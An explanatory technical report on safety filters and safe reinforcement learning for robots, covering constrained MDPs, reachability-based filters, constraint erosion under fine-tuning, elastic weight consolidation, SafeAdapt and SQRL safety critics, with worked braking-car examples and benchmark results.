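# Safety filters kept separate from adapting task policies

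## How a safety filter works and why it is kept apart from the task policy

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it controls. It checks each action the controller proposes, then passes it on, corrects it or replaces it. Engineers put such filters on robots, drones and self-driving cars, where a single bad command can break the machine or hurt someone. The arrangement is also called run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) places it between the primary controller and the "plant", the engineers' word for the machine.

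A safety filter can also preserve safe behavior while the controller keeps learning. A robot that has learned to keep clear of people can stop doing so after its developers train it further to walk faster. One remedy is to move the avoidance out of the task policy and into a filter that the further training doesn't change. However, a filter built for one robot's brakes and sensors can be inaccurate for another robot.

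### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, such as a car's position and speed, and chooses an action, such as how hard to brake. The dynamics, meaning the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, carry the car forward, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Usually it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training changes the weights so as to raise the expected total reward,

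J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where E is the average over many runs, r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The task policy is the part of an agent that proposes actions to earn reward. Fine-tuning changes this part by training it further, starting from the weights of a finished policy. Developers fine-tune when the task changes or when the real world differs from the simulator. *SLowRL* (2026), for example, fine-tunes jumping and trotting policies from simulation on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, where careless trial and error can cause mechanical failure.

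### Safety inside the objective

The usual way to add safety to this picture is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor above. The constrained version adds a cost c(s, a), say 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and a budget d. The agent must then

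maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

The simplest method subtracts a penalty, so that the policy trains on r − λc in place of r. Somebody has to choose λ, and Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, describe the dilemma: a small weight can permit violations and a large one can make the policy timid. Lagrangian methods adjust λ during training instead. After each round they set

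λ ← λ + α (J_c(π) − d),

with α a step size and λ never below zero. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ, the Lagrange multiplier, as the price of violating the constraint. It rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls when the policy has room to spare.

Whether the penalty λ is fixed or changes during training, reward and safety end up in the same weights. Let g_r and g_c be the gradients of reward and cost, which measure how fast each grows as a weight increases. Training moves the policy in the direction g_r − λg_c. *LOCU* (2026) gives this form for any number of constraints. Suppose one weight makes a car faster (g_r = 2) but also makes it crash more (g_c = 1). At λ = 3 the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so training lowers the weight. If the developers then fine-tune on reward alone, the sum is +2 and the weight rises again. If they keep the cost but the new reward is twice as steep, the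 sum is 4 − 3 = +1 and the weight still rises. If λ is a Lagrange multiplier, it would eventually increase in response, but only after the car had crashed often enough to exceed the cost limit.

This report uses "constraint erosion" to mean this loss of learned constraint satisfaction under further training for reward. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) observed it in small grid worlds, even with a penalty on changing the weights that mattered for the old task. They point out that a strong enough reward signal can override any such penalty. If the new task happens to favour the same careful driving, the two gradients agree and little is lost. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question whether an agent that keeps adapting will reliably remember its safety constraints.

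The shared objective causes problems even when the task doesn't change. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that the multiplier tends to oscillate and overshoot, so the policy violates the constraint during training. Their correction damps the oscillation, but *LOCU* reports that with several constraints, only a narrow range of the correction's settings gave relatively stable results.

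The definition itself also has a gap, because J_c is an average. With a cost of 1 per crash, no discounting and a budget of 0.01 per run, a policy that crashes once in every hundred runs satisfies the constraint exactly. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that this permits rare but catastrophic failures, and instead require the probability of ever failing to be zero.

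### The braking car

To rule out failure altogether, a designer first defines the failure set, the states the machine must never enter, such as a collision or a fall.

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall at 10 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The failure set is every position past the face of the wall. A car with speed v and maximum braking b needs v²/(2b) to stop, which here is 100/10 = 10 m. At 8 m from the wall, the car is not yet in the failure set, but it cannot stop in time. Even with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall about 1.1 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) works through the same geometry for a robot and calls such states "collision-free but dynamically already unsafe".

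The safe set contains only the states from which some sequence of actions can avoid the failure set forever. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives an example of a state outside it, in which a drone has hit nothing yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The approaching car is in the safe set when its distance p is at least v²/10, so at 8 m its speed can be at most about 8.9 m/s.

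For a general system they compute the largest safe set with a recursion. Leaving out disturbances such as wind, which the full version handles by assuming the worst case, it is

V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

Here g(s) is the distance from state s to the failure set, counted as negative inside it, and f(s, a) is the next state. V(s) is the smallest margin reached under the best possible sequence of actions, and the largest safe set is every state where V(s) is zero or more. For the car at 8 m, V is −2 because, even under full braking, it would stop 2 m past the face of the wall if the wall were not there.

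This calculation uses only the dynamics f and the failure set, which enters through g. It doesn't use the reward, so the boundary p = v²/10 is the same for a car rewarded for lap times and one rewarded for saving fuel. Moving the wall or weakening the brakes would shift the boundary. Oh and colleagues conclude that engineers can compute a filter once and use it for any number of task policies, provided the dynamics and the failure set stay the same.

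### Monitor, intervention rule, recovery action

Hsu and colleagues divide every safety filter into three parts. A monitor scores the proposed action, and an intervention rule determines what happens when the score is too low. The third part is a recovery action, or a policy of recovery actions (which they call a fallback policy), that can keep the machine safe from then on.

For the car, the recovery action is full braking. Suppose the controller acts every tenth of a second and the car is doing 10 m/s at 11.5 m from the wall. The task policy proposes to hold that speed. The monitor computes the next state, 10 m/s at 10.5 m. Stopping from that speed takes 10 m, so the filter allows the action. One step later the task policy proposes the same thing, but the next state would now be 10 m/s at 9.5 m, half a metre too close to stop in time, so the filter brakes instead. If it keeps braking, the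 car stops half a metre short of the wall.

The monitor tests the state that an action would lead to, and passes the action only if braking would still work from there. Braking is therefore always available at the next step, where the monitor applies the same test again. Hsu and colleagues state this as a theorem. If the system starts in a state that the monitor accepts under the recovery policy, it stays out of the failure set for every possible task policy. This includes a fine-tuned policy, however far its weights have drifted. The theorem assumes that the model behind the monitor is accurate to within the disturbances the designers allowed for. Hsu and colleagues therefore tie any such guarantee to an "operational design domain", a stated range of conditions in which the system has to work.

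Designers have some freedom in choosing how the filter intervenes. The bluntest rule is to switch to the recovery action, which can make a machine jerk back and forth near the edge of the safe set. A gentler rule mixes the policy's command with braking at a fixed ratio once the stopping margin falls below a threshold. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) uses this rule as its base case.

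### Four designs

Four designs recur in work on learning agents. A safety critic is a learned function that scores how likely an action in a given state is to lead to a violation, or how severe the violation would be. A recovery policy is trained only to avoid violations and acts when the task policy's action looks unsafe. A control barrier function is a function of the state that is non-negative in a safe region, and the filter allows only actions that keep it from decreasing faster than a permitted rate. Action projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one that satisfies the safety condition.

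They are often pieces of one system: a critic can serve as the monitor for a recovery policy, and a barrier function can supply the condition for a projection. The car shows how the second pairing works. Take h = p − v²/10, the spare stopping distance, as the barrier function, and allow it to shrink no faster than h itself per second, so that dh/dt ≥ −h. Working this through for an acceleration u gives

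u ≤ 5(h/v − 1).

At 10 m/s and 20 m from the wall, the limit is zero, so the car may hold its speed but not increase it. At the same speed, the limit is −4 m/s² at 12 m and −5 m/s², full braking, at 10 m. If the task policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² at 12 m, projection returns −4 m/s², the nearest permitted value. The switching filter above would have allowed this acceleration and then braked harder a moment later. When the action enters the dynamics linearly, as it does here, finding the nearest safe action is a small quadratic program. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) note in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* that efficient methods solve such programs in real time.

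The car is an easy case because its safe set can be written in one line of algebra. Nobody can write down the set for most robots, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit of computing V numerically at about six continuous state variables. Learned critics avoid that limit but lose the guarantee, because a neural network that approximates V can be wrong in states its training didn't cover. A filter can also be too cautious, in the extreme case keeping a robot safe but useless by never letting it move.

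### What separation leaves open

Every action the task policy proposes passes through the filter first, so the filter is effectively part of the policy's environment. If the policy proposes holding speed and the filter makes the car brake instead, the reward reflects the braking. The environment combined with the filter is called the filtered environment. Oh and colleagues prove that with an ideal filter, which blocks only what it must, training in the filtered environment loses no long-run reward compared with the best safe policy.

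Anisimov and colleagues object that a filter that overrides bad actions may mask the forgetting of safe behaviour instead of preventing it, and that the adapted policy has no certificate of its own. They are right about the policy, since any safe behaviour it has forgotten will be missing if the filter is removed. This matters less for a machine that always runs with its filter, because only the executed action reaches the motors, but the safety case then depends entirely on the filter. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) accepts this dependence and recommends keeping learned policies apart from independently enforced constraints where practicable. It also proposes measuring a system's progress by the share of critical hazards with a barrier that does not rely on the learned policy.

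To tell whether a safety constraint survives fine-tuning, one has to know which parts of the system the new training changed and how often the machine failed afterwards. A frozen filter's parameters are not updated while the task policy adapts, so training on the task reward cannot change the filter.

Freezing a filter's parameters does not guarantee that it stays correct. *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a working filter needs besides correct optimisation: fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions the machine can perform, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. Freezing provides none of these. Worn brakes, a misaligned sensor or a heavier load can each produce a stale filter, one whose judgements are wrong because something its designers relied on has changed. A stale filter will go on passing actions as before.

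## Fine-tuning that makes a policy forget its constraints

Constraint erosion is easy to count in small grid worlds, because one can check every state in which a mistake is possible. Anisimov and colleagues did this with a four-by-four version of Frozen Lake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses ice to reach a goal. The agent moves one cell at a time and earns a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. If it falls into a hole, the episode ends. No filter checks its moves.

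They first trained a policy that was safe on one layout of holes. Then they fine-tuned it on a second layout and tested it again on the first. For the fine-tuning they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The policy's input included a marker for the layout, so it could in principle have learned the new route and kept the old one.

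Back on the first layout, the fine-tuned policy still chose a safe action in 88% of the critical states (cells where at least one move leads into a hole). But only 10% of its episodes were safe, and it never reached the goal.

The two figures are so far apart because the first counts every critical cell once, whether or not the policy ever goes there, while an episode is safe only if every move in it is safe. At test time the policy always takes its top-ranked action, so it follows the same path from the same start, and one unsafe action on that path ends every episode in a hole. The reported mean of 0.10 and standard deviation of 0.30 fit this explanation, because they would result if one run in ten were always safe and the other nine always ended in a hole. The usual 4×4 map has eight cells beside a hole, and seven out of eight is 87.5%, so the policy in each run may have become unsafe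 in just one cell, which lay on its path in nine runs out of ten.

The results differed in Poisoned Apple, their other environment, where the agent walks around a 5×5 grid and earns 1 for each good apple and −1 for each poisoned one. After fine-tuning on a new arrangement of apples, the policy was safe in 93% of the old arrangement's critical states, yet all its episodes in that arrangement were safe because its route missed the cells where it had forgotten the constraint. A different starting cell could have exposed the forgetting. The reward probably also helped preserve safety, since the second task still penalised poisoned apples, whereas a fall on the ice earns the same zero as wandering.

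### Elastic weight consolidation

The standard defence against forgetting is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. Fine-tuning then minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (it has nothing to do with the Lagrange multiplier of the previous section). The importance Fᵢ measures how strongly a small change in weight i alters the probabilities of the old policy's actions, averaged over a sample of states from the old task.

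With EWC, the Frozen Lake policy stayed safe in 94% of the first layout's critical states and in 60% of its episodes, much better than plain PPO. The other 40% of episodes ended in a hole. Only 30% of all episodes reached that layout's goal, so some safe episodes ended without reaching it.

A short calculation shows why the penalty leaks. Suppose the new reward pulls on a weight with a constant slope g. The loss is then lowest where the pull and the penalty balance, at

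θᵢ = θᵢ* + g/(λFᵢ).

Doubling the reward doubles the drift, and no finite λ brings it to zero. Fᵢ is also an average over states, so a weight that determines the action in a single dangerous cell but has little effect elsewhere can be assigned low importance and change a lot.

The gap between the share of safe states and the share of safe episodes widened on larger maps. Anisimov and colleagues also tested a series of maps with holes along the diagonal. From 4×4 to 8×8, the share of critical states in which the EWC policy was safe rose from 67% to 79%, but its share of safe episodes fell from 30% to 12%. Longer routes pass through more cells, so a policy has to retain safe behavior in a larger fraction of them to get across.

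### SafeAdapt

Anisimov and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a hard limit on the weights. Their three-step method, SafeAdapt, makes the policy itself keep its safe behaviour, instead of using a filter to correct its actions at run time.

1. **Label the unsafe actions.** The designer supplies a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly into an unsafe state. On the ice, the rule is that next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe. A program applies the rule everywhere and lists the safe actions for each critical state.
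2. **Certify a box of weights.** The box lets each weight vary by up to αᵢ on either side of its value in the safe policy. An optimiser makes the box as large as it can, subject to a proof that every policy inside it picks a safe action in every critical state.
3. **Clip every update.** Fine-tuning proceeds as usual on the new reward. After each update, any weight that has left its interval goes back to the nearest end of it.

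The proof in the second step uses interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, the product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The next layer takes that range as its input, and the process continues until each action's score has a range. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) developed the box method for classifiers in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, and report that this check takes no more computation than four ordinary passes through the network.

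An optimiser also needs a smooth quantity, but "the top-ranked action is safe" is either true or false, so SafeAdapt uses the total probability of the safe actions instead. It requires this total to exceed M/(1+M) in every critical state, where M is an upper bound on the number of safe actions in any critical state.

To see why that is enough, suppose a state has m safe actions, where m is at most M, with total probability P.

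- Since x/(1+x) grows with x, P is also above m/(1+m).
- The average safe action then has a probability above 1/(1+m), so the likeliest safe action does too.
- The unsafe actions share what is left, 1 − P, which is below 1/(1+m). No single one of them can reach that value.

The most likely action is therefore safe. A simple majority would not guarantee this. If two safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 and an unsafe one has 0.39, the safe actions have 61% of the probability, but the policy still takes the unsafe one. With M = 2 the threshold is two thirds, so this policy fails. The test is stricter than necessary. A policy that gives its one safe action a probability of 0.25 and each of four unsafe actions 0.1875 would act safely, but it fails the threshold of one half.

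In 4×4 Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt kept the policy safe in every critical state and every episode of the first layout. The policy reached the new goal in every run, as it did with plain PPO and EWC, and reached the old goal in 90% of runs. The certificate covers only staying out of the holes, so a policy inside the box can still fail to reach the goal. The box began to restrict learning on the 8×8 map, where SafeAdapt solved the second layout in 88% of runs and the other two methods solved it in every run.

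### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee requires a finite list of states because the program has to check every critical one. A robot's joint angles and speeds are continuous, so its states can't be listed this way. The original method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead uses a sample and adds a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 samples and 99% confidence, their formula gives a margin of about 4.8 percentage points for a quantity such as accuracy. The result bounds only an average, so it permits rare failures, as a cost budget does.

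The designer also has to know the labels, which cover only the next step. That is enough on the ice, where the agent has no momentum, but such labels would come too late for the braking car. The car's labels would have to mark every action that leaves the safe set, which requires a model of the dynamics. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the labels from a shield, a filter computed in advance from such a model, but leave this to future work.

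The box protects only the old task. It doesn't account for the holes in the second layout, so the agent can fall into them while it learns. To protect several tasks, a designer can compute a box for each and keep the weights in the overlap, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do, but the overlap can only shrink as tasks are added. They also point out that the bounds get looser in deeper and wider networks. The early layers may then get intervals so narrow that they are effectively frozen. The Frozen Lake policy had only two hidden layers of 64 units.

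### A constraint that stays while the robot changes

In robotics, the constraint often stays the same while the robot's body or task changes. Coursey and colleagues built a benchmark for this situation using three simulated robots.

- **Damaged HalfCheetah** is a two-legged runner with a speed limit of about 3.2 m/s. Every million time steps it loses its front or back leg, or gets it back.
- **Damaged Ant** is a four-legged robot with a limit of about 2.6 m/s. It loses its two front or two back legs on the same schedule.
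- **Safe Continual World** is a robot arm that closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees.

The two runners earn reward for covering distance, which gives them a direct incentive to exceed the speed limit. The researchers tell the algorithm when a task changes. The constraints are soft, so a violation adds cost without ending the episode. None of the methods uses a safety filter.

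They compared plain PPO with methods from both fields. Among the safe methods, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each update to policies predicted to stay within the cost budget. Two others add a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, and one also uses Stooke and colleagues' damping. PPO with EWC, the continual-learning method, ignores cost. Safe EWC and Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) are attempts to combine the two fields. The table gives averages over tasks and five seeds. "Forgetting" is the reward lost between leaving a task and returning to it, as a share of what the robot had gained by learning. Costs are comparable only within a column.

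| Method | Cheetah reward | Cheetah forgetting | Cheetah cost | Ant cost | Arm success | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 1,010 | 12% | 55,758 |
| PPO, damped Lagrangian | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 801 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO + EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
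| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 11,209 | 79% | 126,259 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |

On the two runners, the safe methods cut the cost by a factor of about nine or more compared with PPO, but CPO had the worst forgetting. EWC without a cost term did almost nothing for safety, and on the Ant its cost was higher than plain PPO's. This is expected, because EWC preserves whatever the old policy did, including a cheetah's learned habit of breaking the speed limit. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that improve themselves, makes the general point: "Retaining task performance does not necessarily retain safety."

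A robot can also have a low cost because it has learned very little. Coursey and colleagues also tested experience replay, which mixes old experience into each update, on the cheetah. The method's cost was only 667, but its reward was 505, about a quarter of PPO's, and a cheetah that slow rarely reaches the speed limit.

The forgetting column measures lost reward, so it can't show whether a policy forgot its constraint. The policy's behaviour when the task changes is better evidence. When the arm switched from the faucet to the button, CPO began knocking the mug around, although the rule about the mug hadn't changed. It did so again when it returned to the button task, even though it had already learned to push the button safely. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets the constraint when the reward changes. CPO was optimising for the cost throughout, so a safety term in the objective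 doesn't prevent a burst of violations when the task changes.

### Two ways to add safety to EWC

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) introduced Safe EWC in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*. It trains PPO with EWC on the reward r − βC, where C is the cost. They chose β = 5 by dividing the highest reward that PPO with EWC had reached by its highest cost. Because the reward penalises cost, EWC also preserves the behaviour of keeping to the speed limit. In the later benchmark, Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both runners, and its reward was close to that of the safe methods.

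On the arm, Safe EWC avoided CPO's burst of violations at the switch but completed only 14% of its tasks. The benchmark kept β = 5 there and measured cost in degrees, so a mug tilted by 20° takes 100 off the reward at every step. That may have taught the arm to keep away from the mug, and so from the goal behind it. The weight can't be the whole explanation, since the two Lagrangian methods set their own weights and did no better. The results for single tasks are even worse. Over the whole button task, Safe EWC had a cost of about 42,000 and a success rate of 39%, while CPO succeeded every time at a cost of about 8,400. The spreads are wide, but Safe EWC's low average on the arm comes from the faucet task, where it succeeded in 3% of attempts, and the drawer task, where it never succeeded.

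CF-EWC changes the importance Fᵢ instead of the reward. It scales each sampled state's contribution by 1/(c + 1), where c is the state's cost, so EWC protects the network weights behind costly behaviour less strongly. For the runners, where the cost is 0 or 1, a violation counts half as much as a safe step. On both runners, CF-EWC earned slightly more reward than PPO with EWC and forgot slightly less, but the cost barely changed. On the arm, it forgot more and succeeded less often. Making unsafe behaviour easier to overwrite does not push the policy towards safe behaviour while the new reward still favours speed.

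Coursey and colleagues also tried moving Safe EWC's penalty out of the reward and adding β times the cost directly to the loss. Violations rose sharply, and they suggest that the cost term was too weak relative to the other terms. It may have had no effect, because the reward, forgetting and cost they report for this variant match those of PPO with EWC to the last digit. A measured cost is constant with respect to the weights, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the gradient. Putting it in the reward does affect training, because it changes which actions PPO reinforces.

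### The same pattern on a real arm

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found a similar split on a KUKA robot arm. They trained a policy in simulation to reach any of four targets using two joints while keeping the joint angles within safety limits. They then continued training it on the real arm, one target at a time, with or without the safety cost and with or without EWC, in all four combinations.

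Training on reward alone raised the reward slightly, but the arm learned to speed up, overshot the target and ran into its joint limits. It did not recover, with or without EWC. The reward design may have contributed, because it deducts the distance to the target at every step until the episode ends, and hitting a joint limit ends the episode and thus the deductions.

With the cost included, the arm kept within the limits on average, even though the researchers had cut the cost budget to a tenth of its value in simulation. EWC then helped with the task itself. Without it, the policy did well on the current target but worse on the other three. EWC slowed adaptation, but the policy did nearly as well on the other targets as on the current one. Safety again reduced task performance, as the arm slowed down near its target and sometimes stayed away from a target close to a joint limit.

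In a harder test, the same combination of cost and EWC raised the arm's success rate at grasping a box from 20% to 60% and removed the collisions and joint-limit violations that the policy from simulation had caused. EWC restrained only the policy's weights. The safety critic kept learning on the real arm along with the policy, so no part of the system was frozen.

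## SQRL: carrying a trained safety critic to a new task

In the robot experiments above, the policy itself had to retain the constraint. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) gives most of that job to a second network, called a safety critic. The method, safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), trains the critic in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator or a slow-moving robot. The critic then restricts the policy while the policy learns a new task in which failures do more harm.

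The two tasks share states, actions and a failure set, but the reward, dynamics and starting states may differ. SQRL needs only an indicator I(s), which is 1 if the robot has failed in state s (by falling over, say) and 0 otherwise. The designer doesn't have to work out which actions are dangerous, as they would to create SafeAdapt's labels. A failure ends the episode.

### The critic's Bellman equation

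The critic Q_safe(s, a) estimates the probability that the robot will eventually fail if it takes action a in state s and follows a policy π from then on. It learns from a Bellman equation, which defines the score of one step in terms of the score of the next:

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ_safe E[Q_safe(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action π chooses there, and E averages over both. A failed state scores 1. Any other state gets the average score of what follows, multiplied by a discount factor γ_safe. During training, a fall first raises the score of the action just before it, then the score of the action before that, and so on.

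The discount determines how early the warning comes. By default, Srinivasan and colleagues set γ_safe to 0.7 and reject actions that score above 0.1. A fall that is certain to happen in k steps scores 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.118 at six steps and 0.082 at seven. An action that makes a fall certain seven steps later therefore passes. With these settings, the warning would come too late for the braking car at 8 m from the wall. Its crash is twelve steps away, so even a perfectly trained critic would score that state at 0.7¹², or about 0.014.

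Designers accept this because, without a discount, the equation can have several solutions. One of them gives every action a score of 1, which satisfies the equation because an action scores 1 whenever all the next actions do. In *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) object that discounting makes critics less accurate, and that designers compensate with conservative thresholds, which limit exploration. Their critic has no discount and avoids the false solution by training on some states that the designer already knows to be safe. They have tried it only on a simulated pendulum.

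In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) tested SQRL's learning rule on two simple systems where the right answer is known for every state. After training on random actions, the critic was reasonably accurate for a particle moving along a line, but less accurate for a simplified car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. A discount of 0.9 worked better than 0.7, and accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. A critic based on the reachability recursion from the first section was almost perfect on both systems, but it had more to learn from, since it received a distance at every step while SQRL's rule received only failure labels.

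### A score that depends on the policy

Because π chooses every later action in the equation, the same action can have different scores under different policies. For example, a careful step is scored as dangerous if the policy usually follows it with a reckless one.

The critic needs examples of failure to learn what leads to it, but data from an early, nearly random policy would make almost everything look unsafe. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore collect data with a policy that the critic is already filtering, and train the critic on a small store of recent runs. They also favour actions that score just below the threshold, so that the critic trains on cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

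Unlike the theory, SQRL's implementation samples the next action a′ in the equation from the unfiltered policy, because a new critic overestimates risk so much that it would reject most safe actions. The trained critic therefore estimates the risk of continuing to act roughly as the policy did towards the end of pre-training. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that policy-dependent safety estimates of this general kind fluctuate as the policy changes, while estimates learned from many past policies are steadier.

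### Masking and fine-tuning

SQRL filters the policy by setting the probability of risky actions to zero and rescaling the rest:

π̄(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) if Q_safe(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise,

where ε is the risk threshold. Since a robot's actions are continuous, the program can't check them all. It draws a number of candidates from the policy, discards those above the threshold and picks one of the others, favouring those the policy was likelier to choose. If every candidate is too risky, it takes the one with the lowest score. In the experiments, such actions typically steadied the robot but kept it from earning much reward for the rest of the episode. SQRL has no separate recovery policy, so even in an emergency it can choose only from what the task policy proposes.

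The new task policy starts from the pre-trained one and learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that also rewards variety in the policy's actions. Leaving out a constant that matters only for setting α, fine-tuning maximises

E[ r(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + ν(ε − Q_safe(s, â)) ],

where r is the new reward, α sets the weight on variety, and â is an action that the policy proposes before masking. The last term is a Lagrange term like those in the first section. Its multiplier ν rises while the proposals score above ε on average and falls while they score below it.

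This term makes the separation partial, because it trains the task policy to propose actions that the mask will accept. Some of the safe behaviour therefore ends up in the task policy's weights, where it is open to constraint erosion. The term is still useful because, if the policy proposed mostly dangerous actions, the mask would often have nothing acceptable to choose from. Unlike the multipliers in the first section, SQRL's multiplier responds to predicted failures, so it can rise before the robot's first fall on the new task.

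### Whether the critic stays frozen

Srinivasan and colleagues' pre-training algorithm includes a step that updates the critic's weights. Their fine-tuning algorithm, as printed, updates only the policy, α and ν, which would make the critic a frozen filter.

The rest of the paper's account is less clear. It describes SQRL as a safety layer that can adapt in parallel with the policy. Its appendix compares fine-tuning the Minitaur (a four-legged robot) with and without further training of the critic. It reports a much higher reward with further training, which it attributes to the critic becoming less pessimistic, but the plot's caption mentions only pre-training. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a critic can carry safety knowledge to a new task, but weaker evidence that it can do so without updates. *Recovery RL* (2020), a later method with a second policy for avoiding violations,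 explicitly keeps updating its safety components.

Updating an old critic may eventually work less well than training a new one. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a critic pre-trained on 64 robot tasks gave better results at first on unseen objects and scenes, but a critic trained from scratch caught up after one further iteration and then overtook it. These critics predicted success at a task, so the result may not carry over to critics that predict failure.

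### Experiments

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated environments and compared it with plain SAC and four earlier safe-learning methods. Every method went through the same pre-training and fine-tuning.

The first environment, the drunk spider, is a flat world in which an agent with noisy movements must reach a goal. A narrow bridge between two lava pits leads straight there, and a longer route goes around them. All the methods learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of 1%. In a separate test with more noise, the agent's route depended on the threshold ε. It took the detour at ε = 0.05 and the bridge at ε = 0.2.

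SQRL sets ε before fine-tuning and keeps it fixed. A more recent transfer method, *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), adjusts its threshold according to how safe the learner has recently been. Its teacher intervenes based on the current safety cost rather than a predicted one.

The Minitaur learned to walk at 0.3 m/s and then had to speed up to 0.4 m/s. During fine-tuning, it fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with plain SAC. It also learned faster with SQRL. With SAC, it kept trying unsafe gaits that ended the episode early, and its reward dropped sharply each time.

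One variant of the task kept the speed at 0.3 m/s but increased the friction of the robot's feet by 25%. Srinivasan and colleagues report that SQRL still worked, and that it also learned safely when they randomised the friction and the masses of the body and legs. This is the most direct evidence in their work that a learned critic can tolerate new dynamics. However, the change in friction was moderate and gave the robot more grip, so the result is little evidence of how SQRL would perform on a slippery floor.

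In the third environment, a simulated five-fingered hand learned to rotate a cube by a quarter turn and then had to rotate it an eighth of a turn further. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but plain SAC rotated it better. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to an overly cautious safety policy. The larger rotation may need movements that usually ended in a drop during pre-training, when the policy had not yet learned to follow them up. A critic carried over from an easier task can therefore also be too cautious. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues propose reducing such over-caution by adjusting how conservative the critic is according to its uncertainty.

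The comparison with plain SAC removes both the mask and the Lagrange term, so it can't show which of them prevented the falls. A comparison with one of the four earlier methods comes closer to separating their effects. That method started from SQRL's pre-trained policy and used the critic's risk estimate as a penalty in learning. SQRL dropped fewer cubes, which suggests that rejecting actions outright prevents some failures that a penalty alone does not.

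### The safety theorem and its assumptions

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the discounted failure probability of the masked policy stays below ε throughout fine-tuning. The proof needs four assumptions, which they make only for the analysis and not for the experiments:

1. The critic gives the true discounted probability of failure for every state and action it has experienced.
2. If an action can lead directly to a failure, it does so with a probability above ε.
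3. The pre-training data cover all the states and actions that occur during fine-tuning.
4. In every state outside the failure set, at least one action has some chance of leading to another state outside it.

A change in the dynamics breaks the first assumption, because the critic learned its averages from the old dynamics. On a slippery floor, the same step from the same posture may end in a fall, but the critic still gives it the same score. New dynamics can also break the second assumption, for example by reducing the chance of falling from 12% to 8%. They can break the fourth by leaving the robot with no action that keeps it upright.

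The third assumption fails when the policy visits new states, even if the dynamics are unchanged. A Minitaur running at 0.4 m/s may pass through postures and speeds that it never reached at 0.3 m/s. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) likewise notes that scores for state-action pairs are meaningful only for actions like those in the training data.

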